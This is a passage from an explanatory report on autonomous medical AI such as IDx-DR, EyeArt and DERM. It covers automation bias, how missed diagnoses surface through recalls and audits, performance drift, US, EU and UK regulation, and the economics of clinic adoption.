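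Better interfaces or training might make review more effective. According to The ASCO Post, Dratsch has suggested displaying the probability of each output, teaching radiologists how the system reasons and making sure they feel responsible for their own decisions. Results for the first two have been discouraging so far. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly changed how well humans and AI performed together. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not stop biased AI from lowering clinicians' accuracy. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not help them recover from its biased answers either.

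Doctors in the Pakistani trial still showed automation bias after 20 hours of training. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial did not test whether training reduces the bias. Martin's result suggests that teaching radiologists to judge their own reliability might help, but it is only a correlation.

Asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer is not a reliable safeguard. Clinicians did this in all seven studies that Campagner and colleagues analyzed, and in four of them the final decisions were still worse than the AI's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who gave their opinion first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's first, and they did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps. Keeping the two readings fully separate and combining them by a fixed rule, as in the Stockholm study, prevents the AI's answer from influencing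 the clinician's. But it requires a full human reading of every case, so it saves much less of the clinician's time than autonomous software would.

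## What has gone wrong, and how would a missed case be found?

When software clears a patient and no clinician looks at the image, a mistake becomes known only if somebody later discovers and reports it. Very few public reports are about autonomous products.

### The public record

In the United States, a manufacturer must report to the FDA any death or serious injury its device may have contributed to, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. For the category that includes IDx-DR, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, FDA's *TPLC* page, a running summary of each type of device, showed one report and no recalls as of May 30, 2026. The count probably starts around 2021, since the page leaves out the authorizations from 2018 and 2020.

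The single report dates from 2025 and is coded as glaucoma and raised eye pressure. The page does not describe what happened. The software may have cleared a patient with glaucoma, which these products are not authorized to detect in the United States, or there may have been another cause.

There has been one report in about five years, but the number of missed cases must be far higher. At the sensitivity measured in the IDx-DR trial, screening 100,000 people would miss about 1,300 cases if 10% of those people had the disease.

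Two recalls involved related products. In January 2022 the Canadian company Diagnos recalled a version of its retinal analysis software, CARA, because some of its AI features may have lacked market approval, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall* (2022). Only one customer had that version. The FDA files CARA under image management, so a search of the retinopathy category would not find this recall. In October 2025 DermaSensor began a recall of its skin cancer devices because they might give incorrect results or delay a referral. The recall covered 343 devices, 9 of them affected, according to the record reproduced in RegDataLab's *Z-0583-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025). Physicians use DermaSensor as an aid, so it is not autonomous.

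European manufacturers announce corrective actions in field safety notices. An ordinary web search finds none for ChestLink, EyeArt or DERM, but this is weak evidence that none exist because each country's regulator publishes its own. In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) posts them in periodic lists such as *Field Safety Notices* (2026). NICE's *Regulatory information*, an older briefing on skin lesion software, says that the MHRA had reported no safety issues. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* searched the European Union's shared device database but found it of little help, and EU officials confirmed in 2023 that the database lacked detailed public information on AI tools for radiology.

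Court records don't show what has gone wrong either. Nash and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that there was no established framework for deciding who is responsible for an AI's error, and that future cases would have to clarify liability. Patients may still have brought claims that were settled privately, as many disputes are, but a patient has to know their case was missed before they can sue.

### Recalls of AI devices in general

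Studies of all AI devices give larger numbers. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 devices on the FDA's AI list against its recall database. Sixty devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) pathway. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

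Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 43 recalled devices among 903, using data up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The link between lacking a study and being recalled was much less certain after adjustment for other features. The autonomous eye-screening systems all had prospective trials, so on this evidence they belong to the group with the lower recall rate.

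In the same study, Ren and colleagues found neither an FDA event report nor a European safety notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They matched records by name, so they may have missed some. Even so, the finding is a reason not to rely on adverse event reports as a warning, because a device with no reports could easily have a problem.

Recalls were also much rarer for standalone software (2.1%) than for software combined with hardware (12.1%). Standalone software may fail less often, but companies can also fix it with updates, and Lee and colleagues could not count updates not labeled as recalls. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that AI devices have lower rates of adverse events and recalls than other devices cleared through the same pathway. The same study found that few of the FDA's summaries described safety risks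 at all, so the lower rates do not prove that AI devices are safer.

### Why a missed diagnosis rarely becomes a report

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 FDA event reports linked to AI devices between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. That may only mean that their manufacturers report diligently. The database doesn't record how often each device is used, so nobody can calculate event rates from the counts. Every report lacked the event's location, and 73% did not record whether the reporter was a health professional.

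The larger problem is that a missed case may not be a malfunction. A test with 87% sensitivity misses 13 of every 100 people with the disease even when it works as its label describes. If sensitivity falls to 70%, something has gone wrong, but no individual patient's record shows it. Babic and colleagues point out that the reporting system checks for faults one patient at a time, whereas a drop like this is visible only across a large group.

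In one reported case, a patient received a negative result in January 2019 from a HeartFlow analysis, which estimates blood flow through the coronary arteries from a scan. The patient later developed serious chest pain. A new CT scan showed that the first result had been wrong, and doctors sent the patient for urgent catheterization. HeartFlow investigated and attributed the error to one of its analysts rather than the software. The miss was found because the symptoms were alarming and somebody connected them to the earlier test.

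Diabetic retinopathy often has no symptoms in its early stages. Nebraska Medicine, an American hospital system, clears patients with a "normal" EyeArt report for another year, according to its *Using AI for immediate, on-site detection of diabetic retinopathy*. If the next test is positive, the specialist has to treat the patient whether or not the earlier result was wrong, and has little reason to ask for the old photographs, which may be in another institution's system. If the patient moves, stops attending or changes clinics, it is even less likely that anyone will connect the disease with the earlier result.

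Removing a human reader also removes the usual way of measuring errors. Radiology departments audit disagreements between readers, and Nash and colleagues note that this is impossible when the software's report is the only one. The NHS has learned about DERM's missed cancers largely from dermatologists who checked the discharges it proposed. In October 2026 DERM went live across 18 NHS trusts in South East England, where it can discharge patients without a dermatologist (Stanciuc, 2026, *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*). Any of these trusts that drop the dermatologist's check will need another way to find missed cancers.

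### How many negatives would someone have to re-read?

The obvious source is a random sample of the cases the software has cleared. Suppose a proportion *p* of them are misses, and an expert re-reads *n*. The chance of finding no misses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is high, a clean sample is unlikely, so a clean sample is evidence that *p* is low. Setting the chance at 5% gives

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), or approximately 3 ÷ *p* when *p* is small.

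If an expert re-reads *n* negative results and finds no misses, the share of negative results that are wrong is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It does not give the share of diseased patients whom the software misses.

A hypothetical small clinic screens 1,000 people a year, and the software clears 800 of them. The clinic could pay an expert to re-read 10% of those cases, or all of them.

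| Miss rate to rule out | Clean re-reads needed | Time at 80 a year | Time at 800 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 150 | 2 years | 2 months |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 4 years | 5 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 37 years | 4 years |

At an assumed $10 per reading, 3,000 re-reads would cost $30,000. A clinic that re-reads every negative also loses most of the benefit of autonomous software. After four years, its findings would apply to software and a camera that it may no longer use.

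These numbers are also minimums, because they assume that the expert finds no misses. If the expert finds one miss, ruling out a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 re-reads, and if the expert finds two, it takes about 6,300. An expert who recognizes only 80% of the misses would have to re-read a quarter more cases.

If 10% of eye-screening patients have the disease, and the AI has 87% sensitivity and 90% specificity, about 1 in 63 of its negative results is wrong. A clinic that re-reads 80 negatives a year should expect to find one or two misses, and has a 28% chance of finding none. If the miss rate doubled, it should expect two or three. The clinic could not tell from a single year's results whether the rate had doubled.

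Detecting rarer and more dangerous misses takes far larger samples. DERM misses about 1 melanoma per 1,000 lesions it clears. A service would need to check roughly 9,000 cleared lesions to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. A regional network might manage that, but a single hospital would struggle.

Pooling sites makes the sample large enough but can hide one bad site. Suppose 20 clinics each contribute 150 re-reads, for a total of 3,000. The software makes no mistakes at 19 of them, but at the twentieth a badly adjusted camera causes it to miss 1 case in every 100 it clears. The average miss rate across all the clinics is 1 in 2,000, well within a target of 1 in 1,000. There is a 22% chance that the audit finds no misses and the failing clinic gets the same clean result as the others. If the audit finds one miss, the organizers could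 easily attribute it to chance. A network should therefore report each site separately and take extra samples wherever something has changed, such as a camera or an operator.

### What changes after installation

An audit describes a system's performance only during the period it covers. Drift is a change in that performance after deployment as equipment, patients or practice change. Babic and colleagues distinguish two forms. In covariate shift, the mix of patients or images changes. In concept drift, the relationship between the image and the correct answer changes, for example because a screening program redefines which cases need a referral.

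The camera alone can affect the software's accuracy. When Eyenuk added a Topcon camera to EyeArt's authorization, it tested the software on 336 eyes. For more-than-mild retinopathy, specificity was 86.4% with the existing Canon camera and 91.1% with the Topcon, while sensitivity was 95.9% and 94.4%, respectively (Innolitics' *EyeArt v2.2.0*). Among 1,000 healthy eyes, that would mean 136 false alarms with the Canon and 89 with the Topcon, though part of the difference could be chance because the test was so small. The manufacturer of LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR) avoids this problem by restricting the software to images from a single camera model (Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use*), but that doesn't protect against a dirty lens or a new operator.

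Software updates are another difficulty because evidence about one version may not apply to the next. Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use* (2026) for DERM version 5.0 and the company's patient instructions for version 5.1 both date from May 2026. Evidence accumulates much more slowly than new versions appear. NICE's *Committee discussion* describes company data on 85,955 lesions that DERM assessed between April 2020 and November 2023. Only 27,747 had both an assessment by a recent version and a final outcome that could count toward sensitivity. A company can rerun stored images through each new version, as the makers of IDx-DR did in 2022, but old images cannot reveal a problem with new cameras or patients.

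The eye-screening system MONA was less sensitive in older people in the London comparison, so its sensitivity could also fall at a clinic whose patients became older on average, even if the software stayed the same. All of these examples are differences between cameras, software versions or groups of patients, not documented declines at a working clinic. Few clinics measure their misses, so a decline could go unrecorded.

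### Ways of watching for it

Re-reading a random sample of cleared cases is the most direct check, and it is practical for large programs. A program that clears 30,000 people a year would re-read 3,000 cases with a 10% sample. Re-reading cannot reveal disease that the image did not capture, and readers may look less carefully when they know that every case has already passed as normal. Mixing in some known positives would test their attention.

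Linking negative results to later diagnoses can find disease that no reader could have seen in the image. A cancer registry could show which people developed melanoma after DERM discharged them. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* argues for such follow-up by analogy with drugs, which researchers keep monitoring for safety after approval. The method covers every patient in the linked records, not just a sample, but it is slow. Breast screening needs about two years of follow-up to count interval cancers, and by then the software may have been updated several times. Linkage also depends on records that follow patients between institutions, and someone must still review the original image to distinguish a missed cancer from a new one.

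Tracking the software's output is cheap and fast. A clinic can chart the share of patients flagged and the share of unreadable images every week, and a sudden jump after a camera change is a good reason to investigate. But this method is poor at detecting a loss of sensitivity. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, software with 90% specificity and 87% sensitivity flags 177 people and misses 13 cases. If sensitivity falls to 70%, it flags 160 and misses 30. Misses more than double, but a drop of 17 flags is within normal year-to-year variation. The change would be even harder to see in breast cancer screening, where the disease is much rarer.

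Automatic reversion to human reading, as in Vara's ATMON, limits the damage once one of these signals appears, but it cannot respond to a problem that the signals do not show. A clinic can also limit reversion to the affected scans. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of prostate MRI rule-out software that begins to miss more cancers under one scanner setting. The hospital turns off the rule-out function for that setting and sends those scans to radiologists until the manufacturer corrects the fault.

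That works in a radiology department, where radiologists can take over the reading. A primary care office that screens for retinopathy has nobody on site who can do this, so it would have to send the photographs to a remote grader or refer every patient with diabetes to an eye specialist. Before the software fails, the office needs to arrange one of these and decide who will recall the patients cleared while the fault went unnoticed.

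## Why did regulators allow the human reader to be removed?

When the FDA authorized IDx-DR in April 2018, it accepted that the software would miss some people with retinopathy and that no clinician would look at their photographs. One important reason was that many Americans with diabetes were not getting their eyes examined. About half did not see an eye doctor every year, said Malvina Eydelman, who ran the FDA's ophthalmic device division, quoted by the University of Iowa Research Park (2018). Since nobody had to interpret the photographs, doctors outside eye care could use the software. Primary care doctors see patients with diabetes far more often than eye specialists do, according to Reuters' *U.S. FDA approves AI device to detect diabetic eye disease* (2018).

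### The case for IDx-DR

The FDA authorized the software only for a narrow use, according to the agency's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces. IDx could sell it only for adults with diabetes who had never been diagnosed with retinopathy, and the labeling described these patients as stable and free of visual symptoms. Someone with known retinopathy or blurred vision needs a specialist whatever the photographs show, so a false negative could do that person much more harm. The authorization also covered only one disease and one camera model.

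The summary attributes the trial's preset minimums to regulatory requirements and the expected number of participants, but doesn't explain why 85% sensitivity was enough. That minimum allows the system to miss 15 of every 100 cases. This would be hard to defend if a specialist would otherwise examine all 100 people, but much easier if half of them would not be examined at all.

IDx also had to test the software where clinics would use it, with the type of staff who would operate it. During training, each operator had to photograph ten people successfully. IDx aimed to get usable photographs from at least 80% of participants and got them from 96%.

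The FDA saw no significant risk in a false alarm, because it leads only to a specialist's examination, which people with diabetes are supposed to have every year anyway.

For negative results, the FDA relied mainly on the slow progress of the disease and on repeat screening. This safeguard works only if patients come back. Software with 87% sensitivity misses 13 of every 100 people with the disease. If all 13 returned a year later and the software had the same sensitivity, it would find 11 of them. If only half returned, it would find about 6, and 7 would still have undetected disease. These figures may be optimistic, because the software tends to repeat its mistakes on an eye that has not changed. The FDA's summary gives no estimate of how many patients return.

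### The special controls

The FDA can attach "special controls" to the category that a De Novo authorization creates. Every later device in the category must also meet these requirements. The eCFR (2026), the US government's online edition of federal regulations, lists six for retinal diagnostic software in section 886.1100 of Title 21:

1. **Software documentation.** The manufacturer must analyze what could go wrong and test the software accordingly. It must describe the algorithms, explain how camera hardware affects performance and set minimum specifications for it. It also needs a process for handling security vulnerabilities and measures to deal with incorrect patient reports and operator failures.
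2. **Clinical data.** A study must measure sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values under the expected conditions of use, with a confidence interval for each. It must also measure how much results vary between operators and cameras. The analysis cannot treat a patient's two eyes as independent without a good reason.
3. **Training.** The manufacturer must provide a program that teaches users to take and process good images.
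4. **Human factors testing.** The manufacturer must test how the training affects users' performance.
5. **A protocol for changes.** It must define how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For IDx-DR, a change of that size requires a new 510(k) submission before sale.
6. **Labeling.** This must include instructions, a description of the images and results, warnings about image quality, and a summary of the clinical study and its findings. It must also warn that the device does not screen for other diseases or treat the one it detects, and that its result is only a screening diagnosis, so patients need follow-up care.

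The FDA's special controls set no minimum sensitivity or specificity. The 85% threshold applied to IDx's trial, and the FDA can apply a different one to the next product. They also do not require anyone to re-read negative results or measure accuracy after the product goes on sale.

### How later systems followed

The FDA calls the earlier device in a 510(k) comparison the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any technical differences must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. Eyenuk designed EyeArt's trial to support a De Novo request because no predicate existed when the trial began. After the FDA authorized IDx-DR, Eyenuk could file a 510(k) with IDx-DR as the predicate.

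The two products were similar, but the comparison reproduced by Innolitics shows some differences. EyeArt gave separate results for each eye and for sight-threatening disease, used a different camera, and had a slightly broader indication that included people diagnosed with mild retinopathy. Eyenuk argued that these differences did not change the intended use, and the FDA found the products substantially equivalent. AEYE-DS later became the first fully autonomous system cleared for a handheld camera, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Clears AI Device for Portable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*.

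iPredict-DR, which the FDA cleared in July 2026, used a 2021 version of IDx-DR as its predicate. Its users train themselves for half an hour at most, compared with the four-hour course in the IDx-DR trial. When three operators photographed the same eyes, iPredict-DR gave all three the same result 91% of the time. The study's target was 80%. IDx-DR's results had agreed 99.6% of the time, but that figure counted people instead of eyes and left out unreadable photographs, so the real difference is probably smaller.

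Approving each new product by comparing it with an earlier one could let standards slip a little each time. The requirement for clinical data limits this risk, and the newest product is about as accurate as the first.

### Europe: supervising the system

European law doesn't require a predicate. It classifies diagnostic software by how much harm a wrong decision could do. Such software is normally in class IIa, but it is in class IIb if an error could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if an error could cause death or irreversible harm. ChestLink and Vara's mammography software are in class IIb, and DERM is in class III. A missed breast cancer can be as fatal as a missed melanoma, so the rule alone does not easily explain why DERM is in a higher class than Vara's software.

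For both classes, a notified body examines the manufacturer's quality system and clinical evidence before issuing a certificate, then audits the manufacturer regularly. It reviews the technical file of every class III device, but for most class IIb devices it can review a representative sample of the manufacturer's devices. Notified bodies generally don't publish their reasoning, so outsiders can't reconstruct the decision on ChestLink as they can the decision on IDx-DR.

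The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Vara interprets this as keeping a human "on the loop", who supervises the system as a whole and can take back control, rather than "in the loop", who would approve each result. Vara's monitoring system, ATMON, is meant to keep a human on the loop.

The text of the Act supports this interpretation well. It requires that people be able to monitor, override and stop a high-risk system, with measures that suit the system's risks and autonomy. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, it generally requires two people to verify each match before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for medical images. But Oxipit has cited the Act as one reason physicians in Leiden still validate ChestLink's results. Hospitals may therefore keep the human reader because they are unsure what the law allows.

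### Britain: a human signature

In Britain, a certificate alone does not allow software to report X-rays autonomously. The country's radiation regulations require an identified referrer, practitioner and operator for every imaging study, and a human operator must sign the final report. Nash and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that these requirements make autonomous reporting illegal. The regulations also treat a report as a clinical evaluation that covers the implications of the findings. Those implications depend on why the patient had the X-ray, so software that is given only the image cannot fully evaluate them.

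These rules apply because X-rays use radiation, so they do not cover photographs of the skin. English hospitals cannot let ChestLink report a healthy person's chest X-ray, even though they can let DERM discharge a patient with a suspicious mole. This is strange if the rules are meant to keep humans involved where a mistake is most likely to cause harm.

Data protection law is a smaller obstacle. Nash and colleagues interpret Article 22 of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation as giving patients the right to opt out of significant decisions made solely by a computer, including diagnoses. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote these rules but kept stricter conditions for decisions that use health data. A hospital could keep a radiologist available for patients who opt out, although this would complicate its workflow.

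Removing the signature requirement would take a change in the regulations. Nash and colleagues want regulators, professional bodies and patients to agree first on what level of safety would justify it. They propose that software should perform at least as well as the Royal College of Radiologists expects of humans who report chest X-rays. Public support may be harder to get, since in a survey they cite, 80% of respondents supported the use of AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

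### The radiologists' objections

In February 2020 the FDA held a workshop on AI in medical imaging, which discussed software that could identify normal examinations by itself. The American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) responded with a joint letter asking the agency not to create a route to market for such software yet. Ridley, in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, describes their objections:

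- Hospitals use different machines and imaging protocols, and published studies suggested that algorithms often performed poorly when the patients varied.
- Nobody had a dependable way to ensure that an algorithm would keep performing well over time.
- Software that replaced a physician should be as safe and effective as that physician, including in using the patient's context and noticing secondary findings.

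The societies wanted the FDA to wait until AI was in wider use under supervision and researchers had documented its safety. They suggested starting with autonomous software that looks for undiagnosed chronic conditions, such as emphysema or osteoporosis, in scans taken for another reason. Radiologists often notice these conditions, but the findings get overlooked in their reports. Software could send the findings directly to the patient's care team.

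Having the software add findings to a scan that a radiologist still reads would be a much safer start. It would also leave radiologists' work intact, and both societies represent people whose income depends on reading images. Their objections still deserve weight because later studies have borne out their concerns about varied equipment and missing context.

The societies have since become somewhat more open to the idea. In 2024, they and three other radiology organizations issued a statement that offered ways to assess whether a tool might be suitable for autonomous use, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Global societies issue statement on use of radiology AI*. Radiologists elsewhere remain cautious. The Australian and New Zealand college has published a position statement on autonomous AI and asks its members to supervise AI tools closely, according to AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology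 AI oversight*.

### A petition to relax the rules

A dispute over assistive software shows where the American societies and the FDA stand now. In October 2025 Harrison.ai petitioned the agency to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review if the manufacturer already had clearance for a similar type of product. The petition covered software that detects, diagnoses or prioritizes suspicious findings for a human reader. Manufacturers would have had to monitor their products after sale. The agency announced the request in *Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification* (2025).

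In *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026), the American College of Radiology asked for strict conditions rather than rejecting the idea outright. One was that the main users be able to interpret the images without the software, whose role is to augment expert judgment, not replace it. That condition would rule out IDx-DR if it were applied to eye screening, since primary care staff cannot grade the photographs. The college also wanted manufacturers to take part in an independent national registry that compares performance between sites. A few months later, it approved its first practice guidelines for imaging AI (*First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*, 2026).

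RSNA (2026) opposed the exemption. It argued that AI failures can appear as missed findings or delayed diagnoses instead of obvious malfunctions, and that monitoring after sale is too underdeveloped to replace review before sale. It wanted manufacturers and users to report performance problems directly to the FDA.

The FDA refused the petition on April 1, 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency doubted whether success with one product showed that a company could develop another. It had looked at several years of applications for one type of detection or diagnosis software. It eventually cleared them all, but it had put each one on hold at some point, partly because of problems with performance testing or results. Many of the applications came from companies that already had a clearance.

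The petition had also claimed that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less safe. The FDA disagreed, because a patient's true condition is often unknown when the software gives its result. On a screening mammogram, for example, a radiologist may not be able to tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy. In the FDA's view, having a radiologist review the results does not remove the need for testing before sale. An autonomous product has no radiologist reviewing its results, so the FDA is unlikely to review it less strictly.

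Software that reports on images without a clinician's review would lack an obvious predicate, because the FDA's existing categories for this kind of software assume that a clinician reads the image. A company that wanted to remove the reader would probably need a De Novo authorization or premarket approval. The report-drafting software that the agency has given priority status still needs a radiologist's signature.

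### Why the eye came before the chest

The two tasks differ in several ways that matter to a regulator.

| | Diabetic eye screening | Reporting normal chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| What the software must rule out | One disease | Every important finding |
| Patients | No eye symptoms | Often ill |
| Equipment | A specified camera | Many machines and protocols |
| After a negative result | Another screening in a year | Usually no planned repeat |
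| Who would otherwise read the image | Often nobody | A radiologist |

The first four differences make the eye an easier technical and clinical problem. The fifth changes what developers have to prove. Radiology patients already get a human reading, so autonomous software there mainly saves time, and its developers have to show that it does not add serious errors.

Like eye screening, breast screening looks for one main disease in people without symptoms, uses standard views and repeats the test at regular intervals. Yet the FDA does not appear to have authorized software to clear mammograms without a radiologist's review. This may be because radiologists already read mammograms, and because a missed breast cancer is usually more urgent than missed early retinopathy.

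However, regulators have sometimes allowed automation where humans already read the tests. The FDA let AutoPap replace human readers for some smear tests, and Europe certified ChestLink for chest X-rays. The order in which the US allowed autonomous systems therefore also reflects how the FDA creates new device categories and the opposition it heard from radiologists.

### State permission and state limits

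State governments can also allow software to act without a clinician. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions without a doctor approving each renewal. The state's AI office can waive some state rules for companies that test a product under agreed conditions. Physicians had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software could act alone. The permission came from a state waiver, not an FDA review of the software as a medical device, so it did not depend on a pivotal trial like IDx-DR's.

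Other states have moved in the opposite direction. Since 2025, California has required that a licensed clinician, not software alone, make any decision by a health insurer to refuse care as medically unnecessary. That law concerns payment, but a Texas law from the same year allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis only if they review the records it creates. A primary care doctor who reads IDx-DR's written result might satisfy that requirement without being able to judge the photographs.

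More laws may follow. Pennsylvania's House of Representatives has passed a bill on AI in health care that emphasizes physician oversight (American College of Radiology, 2025), and legislators across the country were filing AI bills in early 2026 (American College of Radiology, 2026). The FDA decides which devices companies may sell, but states regulate the practice of medicine, so a clinic with an FDA-authorized product may still need a clinician to make the final decision.

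## Why have some hospitals and clinics adopted it, and most not?

Regulatory permission has not led to wide use, even for diabetic eye screening, where autonomous software has been legal in the United States since 2018. Shah and colleagues searched the records of 62 American health organizations for billing code 92229, which clinicians have used since January 2021 to charge for retinal photographs that software interprets by itself (Hutton 2024, *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*). In 2023 the organizations billed it 58.6 times per 100,000 patients with diabetes, or about once for every 1,700 patients.

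### How many people get the test?

Use of the billing code for the AI test hardly changed between 2021 and 2023, while remote human reading of retinal photographs rose 185%. Some clinics were therefore willing to photograph eyes but sent the pictures to a human reader. More than 80% of the patients who had the AI test lived in the South, compared with 40% of those who had other retinal imaging, so a few health systems may account for most of the tests. The records exclude tests that clinics did not bill.

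Insurance claims also show low use. Wu, Wu and colleagues found 15,097 claims for the code between January 2021 and June 2023 (*Characterizing the clinical adoption of medical AI through U.S. insurance claims*, 2023). They estimate that their database, made up largely of commercial health plans, covers around 40% of American claims. That would put the national total at roughly 16,000 tests a year, in a country where about 38 million people have diabetes. In a different set of commercial claims, Zhang, Jin and colleagues counted 14,133 uses of any AI software among 16 million adults from 2018 to 2023 (*AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, 2026). Three-quarters were analyses of heart scans, which leaves at most 3,558 eye tests.

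More recent figures come from the manufacturers. KFF Health News' *As AI Eye Exams Prove Their Worth, Lessons for Future Tech Emerge* reported that in 2024 Digital Diagnostics said about 600 sites used its system, and AEYE Health said its total was in the "low hundreds". In March 2026, Hanhart and colleagues cited a company figure of more than 1,000 clinics for IDx-DR. These counts do not show how many patients each site tests. Tarzana Treatment Centers, a drug-treatment provider in Southern California, did about 700 tests in a year across its clinics. If each of 1,000 sites did as many, they would reach under 2% of Americans with diabetes in a year.

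### What a test earns and costs

Medicare set a national rate of $45.36 for the test in 2021. For 2023, Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* gives a rate of $45.75, while Eyes On Eyecare gives $40.28. Eyes On Eyecare also reports that Medicare paid $29.14 that year if a physician read the photographs remotely and $17.35 if other staff did. Private insurers can pay much more. KFF Health News reports a median negotiated rate of $127.81, but that figure appears to come from research by Wu and colleagues, who collected these rates from only one insurer in two states.

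A billing code does not guarantee payment. Medicare paid only about a third of radiologists' claims for AI software between 2018 and 2023, according to AuntMinnie's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*. Coverage of the eye test seems better. MDedge reports that many commercial plans and state Medicaid programs pay for it.

On the cost side, a camera can cost up to $20,000. The companies generally charge a subscription or license fee for the software, but they declined to tell KFF Health News how much. A clinic can work out how many tests it needs to break even:

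tests per year = fixed yearly costs ÷ (payment per test − cost per test).

Suppose a clinic spreads the price of a $20,000 camera over five years and spends another $1,000 a year on maintenance and training, for fixed costs of $5,000 a year. Each test also costs $5 in staff time. The table shows the break-even volume at three invented software fees.

| Software fee per test | All patients at the Medicare rate ($45.36) | Half Medicare, half private | All patients at the private rate ($127.81) |
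|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 165 | 70 | 45 |
| $25 | 326 | 89 | 52 |
| $40 | 13,889 | 121 | 61 |

At the Medicare rate, a $40 fee leaves a margin of 36 cents per test, so the clinic would never recover the cost of the camera. With better-paying patients, the fee matters much less.

Whether a practice can break even also depends on its size. A doctor with 2,000 patients might have 220 with diabetes, and if half of them already see an eye specialist, 110 remain to be tested. That is enough for one doctor to break even with a mix of patients at a $25 fee, but at the Medicare rate alone, three such doctors would have to share a camera to break even.

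Photographs that the software cannot read raise the break-even volume. If one patient in five gets no result and the clinic can bill only for results, the volume at the Medicare rate and a $25 fee rises from 326 tests to 443 attempts. This assumes that the company also charges only for results. Hanhart and colleagues report that 12–43% of images are unreadable when clinics don't widen the pupils, so one in five is not a pessimistic assumption.

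### Getting paid to close a care gap

Clinics can also earn money from the test indirectly. American health plans report what share of their members with diabetes have had an eye exam, as part of a set of quality measures called HEDIS. A plan may pay clinics extra for examining members who have no exam on record. In 2020, the nonprofit that maintains HEDIS changed the measure so that an autonomous test counts. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* lists this change among the steps that secured payment for the technology. Medicare has a similar measure for clinicians, covering patients aged 18 to 75, according to MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS Quality Measure 117*.

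For example, a clinic might have 500 patients with diabetes, 250 of whom have had an exam this year. A plan offers $5,000 if the share reaches 60%, so the clinic needs 50 more exams. At the Medicare rate and a $25 software fee, 50 tests would leave the clinic $4,232 short of its fixed costs. The bonus would turn that into a surplus of $768. With only 49 more exams, the clinic would get no bonus under this plan.

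AEYE Health uses this argument in its marketing, pointing out that the gap closes before the patient leaves the building. The argument is commercially sound, but the measure rewards only the exam, so a clinic can collect the bonus even if none of the patients it flags sees a specialist.

A health system that owns an eye clinic can also earn money by treating the patients it refers. Lindsie Buchholz of Nebraska Medicine told KFF Health News that better compliance with screening, together with the extra referrals, "kind of helps the camera pay for itself". An independent primary care office pays for the camera but earns nothing from the specialist's work.

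### Who keeps the savings?

A Canadian study from 2026 shows how a test can save a lot of money without giving a clinic much reason to buy it. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) describes the analysis by Di Matteo, Whitestone and Bhambhwani. It used the results of 202 patients whom a clinic in Thunder Bay, Ontario, had screened with EyeArt, and compared the costs with those of a hypothetical service that sends everyone to an ophthalmologist. EyeArt screening led to 55 referrals, 42 for patients with a positive result and 13 for patients who could not complete the test.

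| Cost per 100 patients (Canadian dollars) | AI screening | Everyone to an ophthalmologist |
|---|---|---|
| AI test fees | 5,686 | 0 |
| Ophthalmologists' fees | 2,233 | 8,240 |
| Patients' and caregivers' time, travel and lost income | 5,729 | 19,998 |
| Total | 13,648 | 28,238 |

AI screening cut the total cost by 52%, but about 98% of the saving went to patients and their caregivers. The health system saved only $3.21 per patient. Canada has no billing rate for the test, so the researchers used the American Medicare fee, converted to $56.86. At any fee above about $60, AI screening would cost the health system more than sending everyone to an ophthalmologist. A clinic would want a higher fee, especially since the analysis left out the cost of equipment the clinic already had.

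The study did not test EyeArt's accuracy, and it counted the same number of diagnosed cases for EyeArt and the traditional service. It also assumed that everyone would go to the ophthalmologist. Many would not, which would lower the cost of the traditional service but also the number of cases it found.

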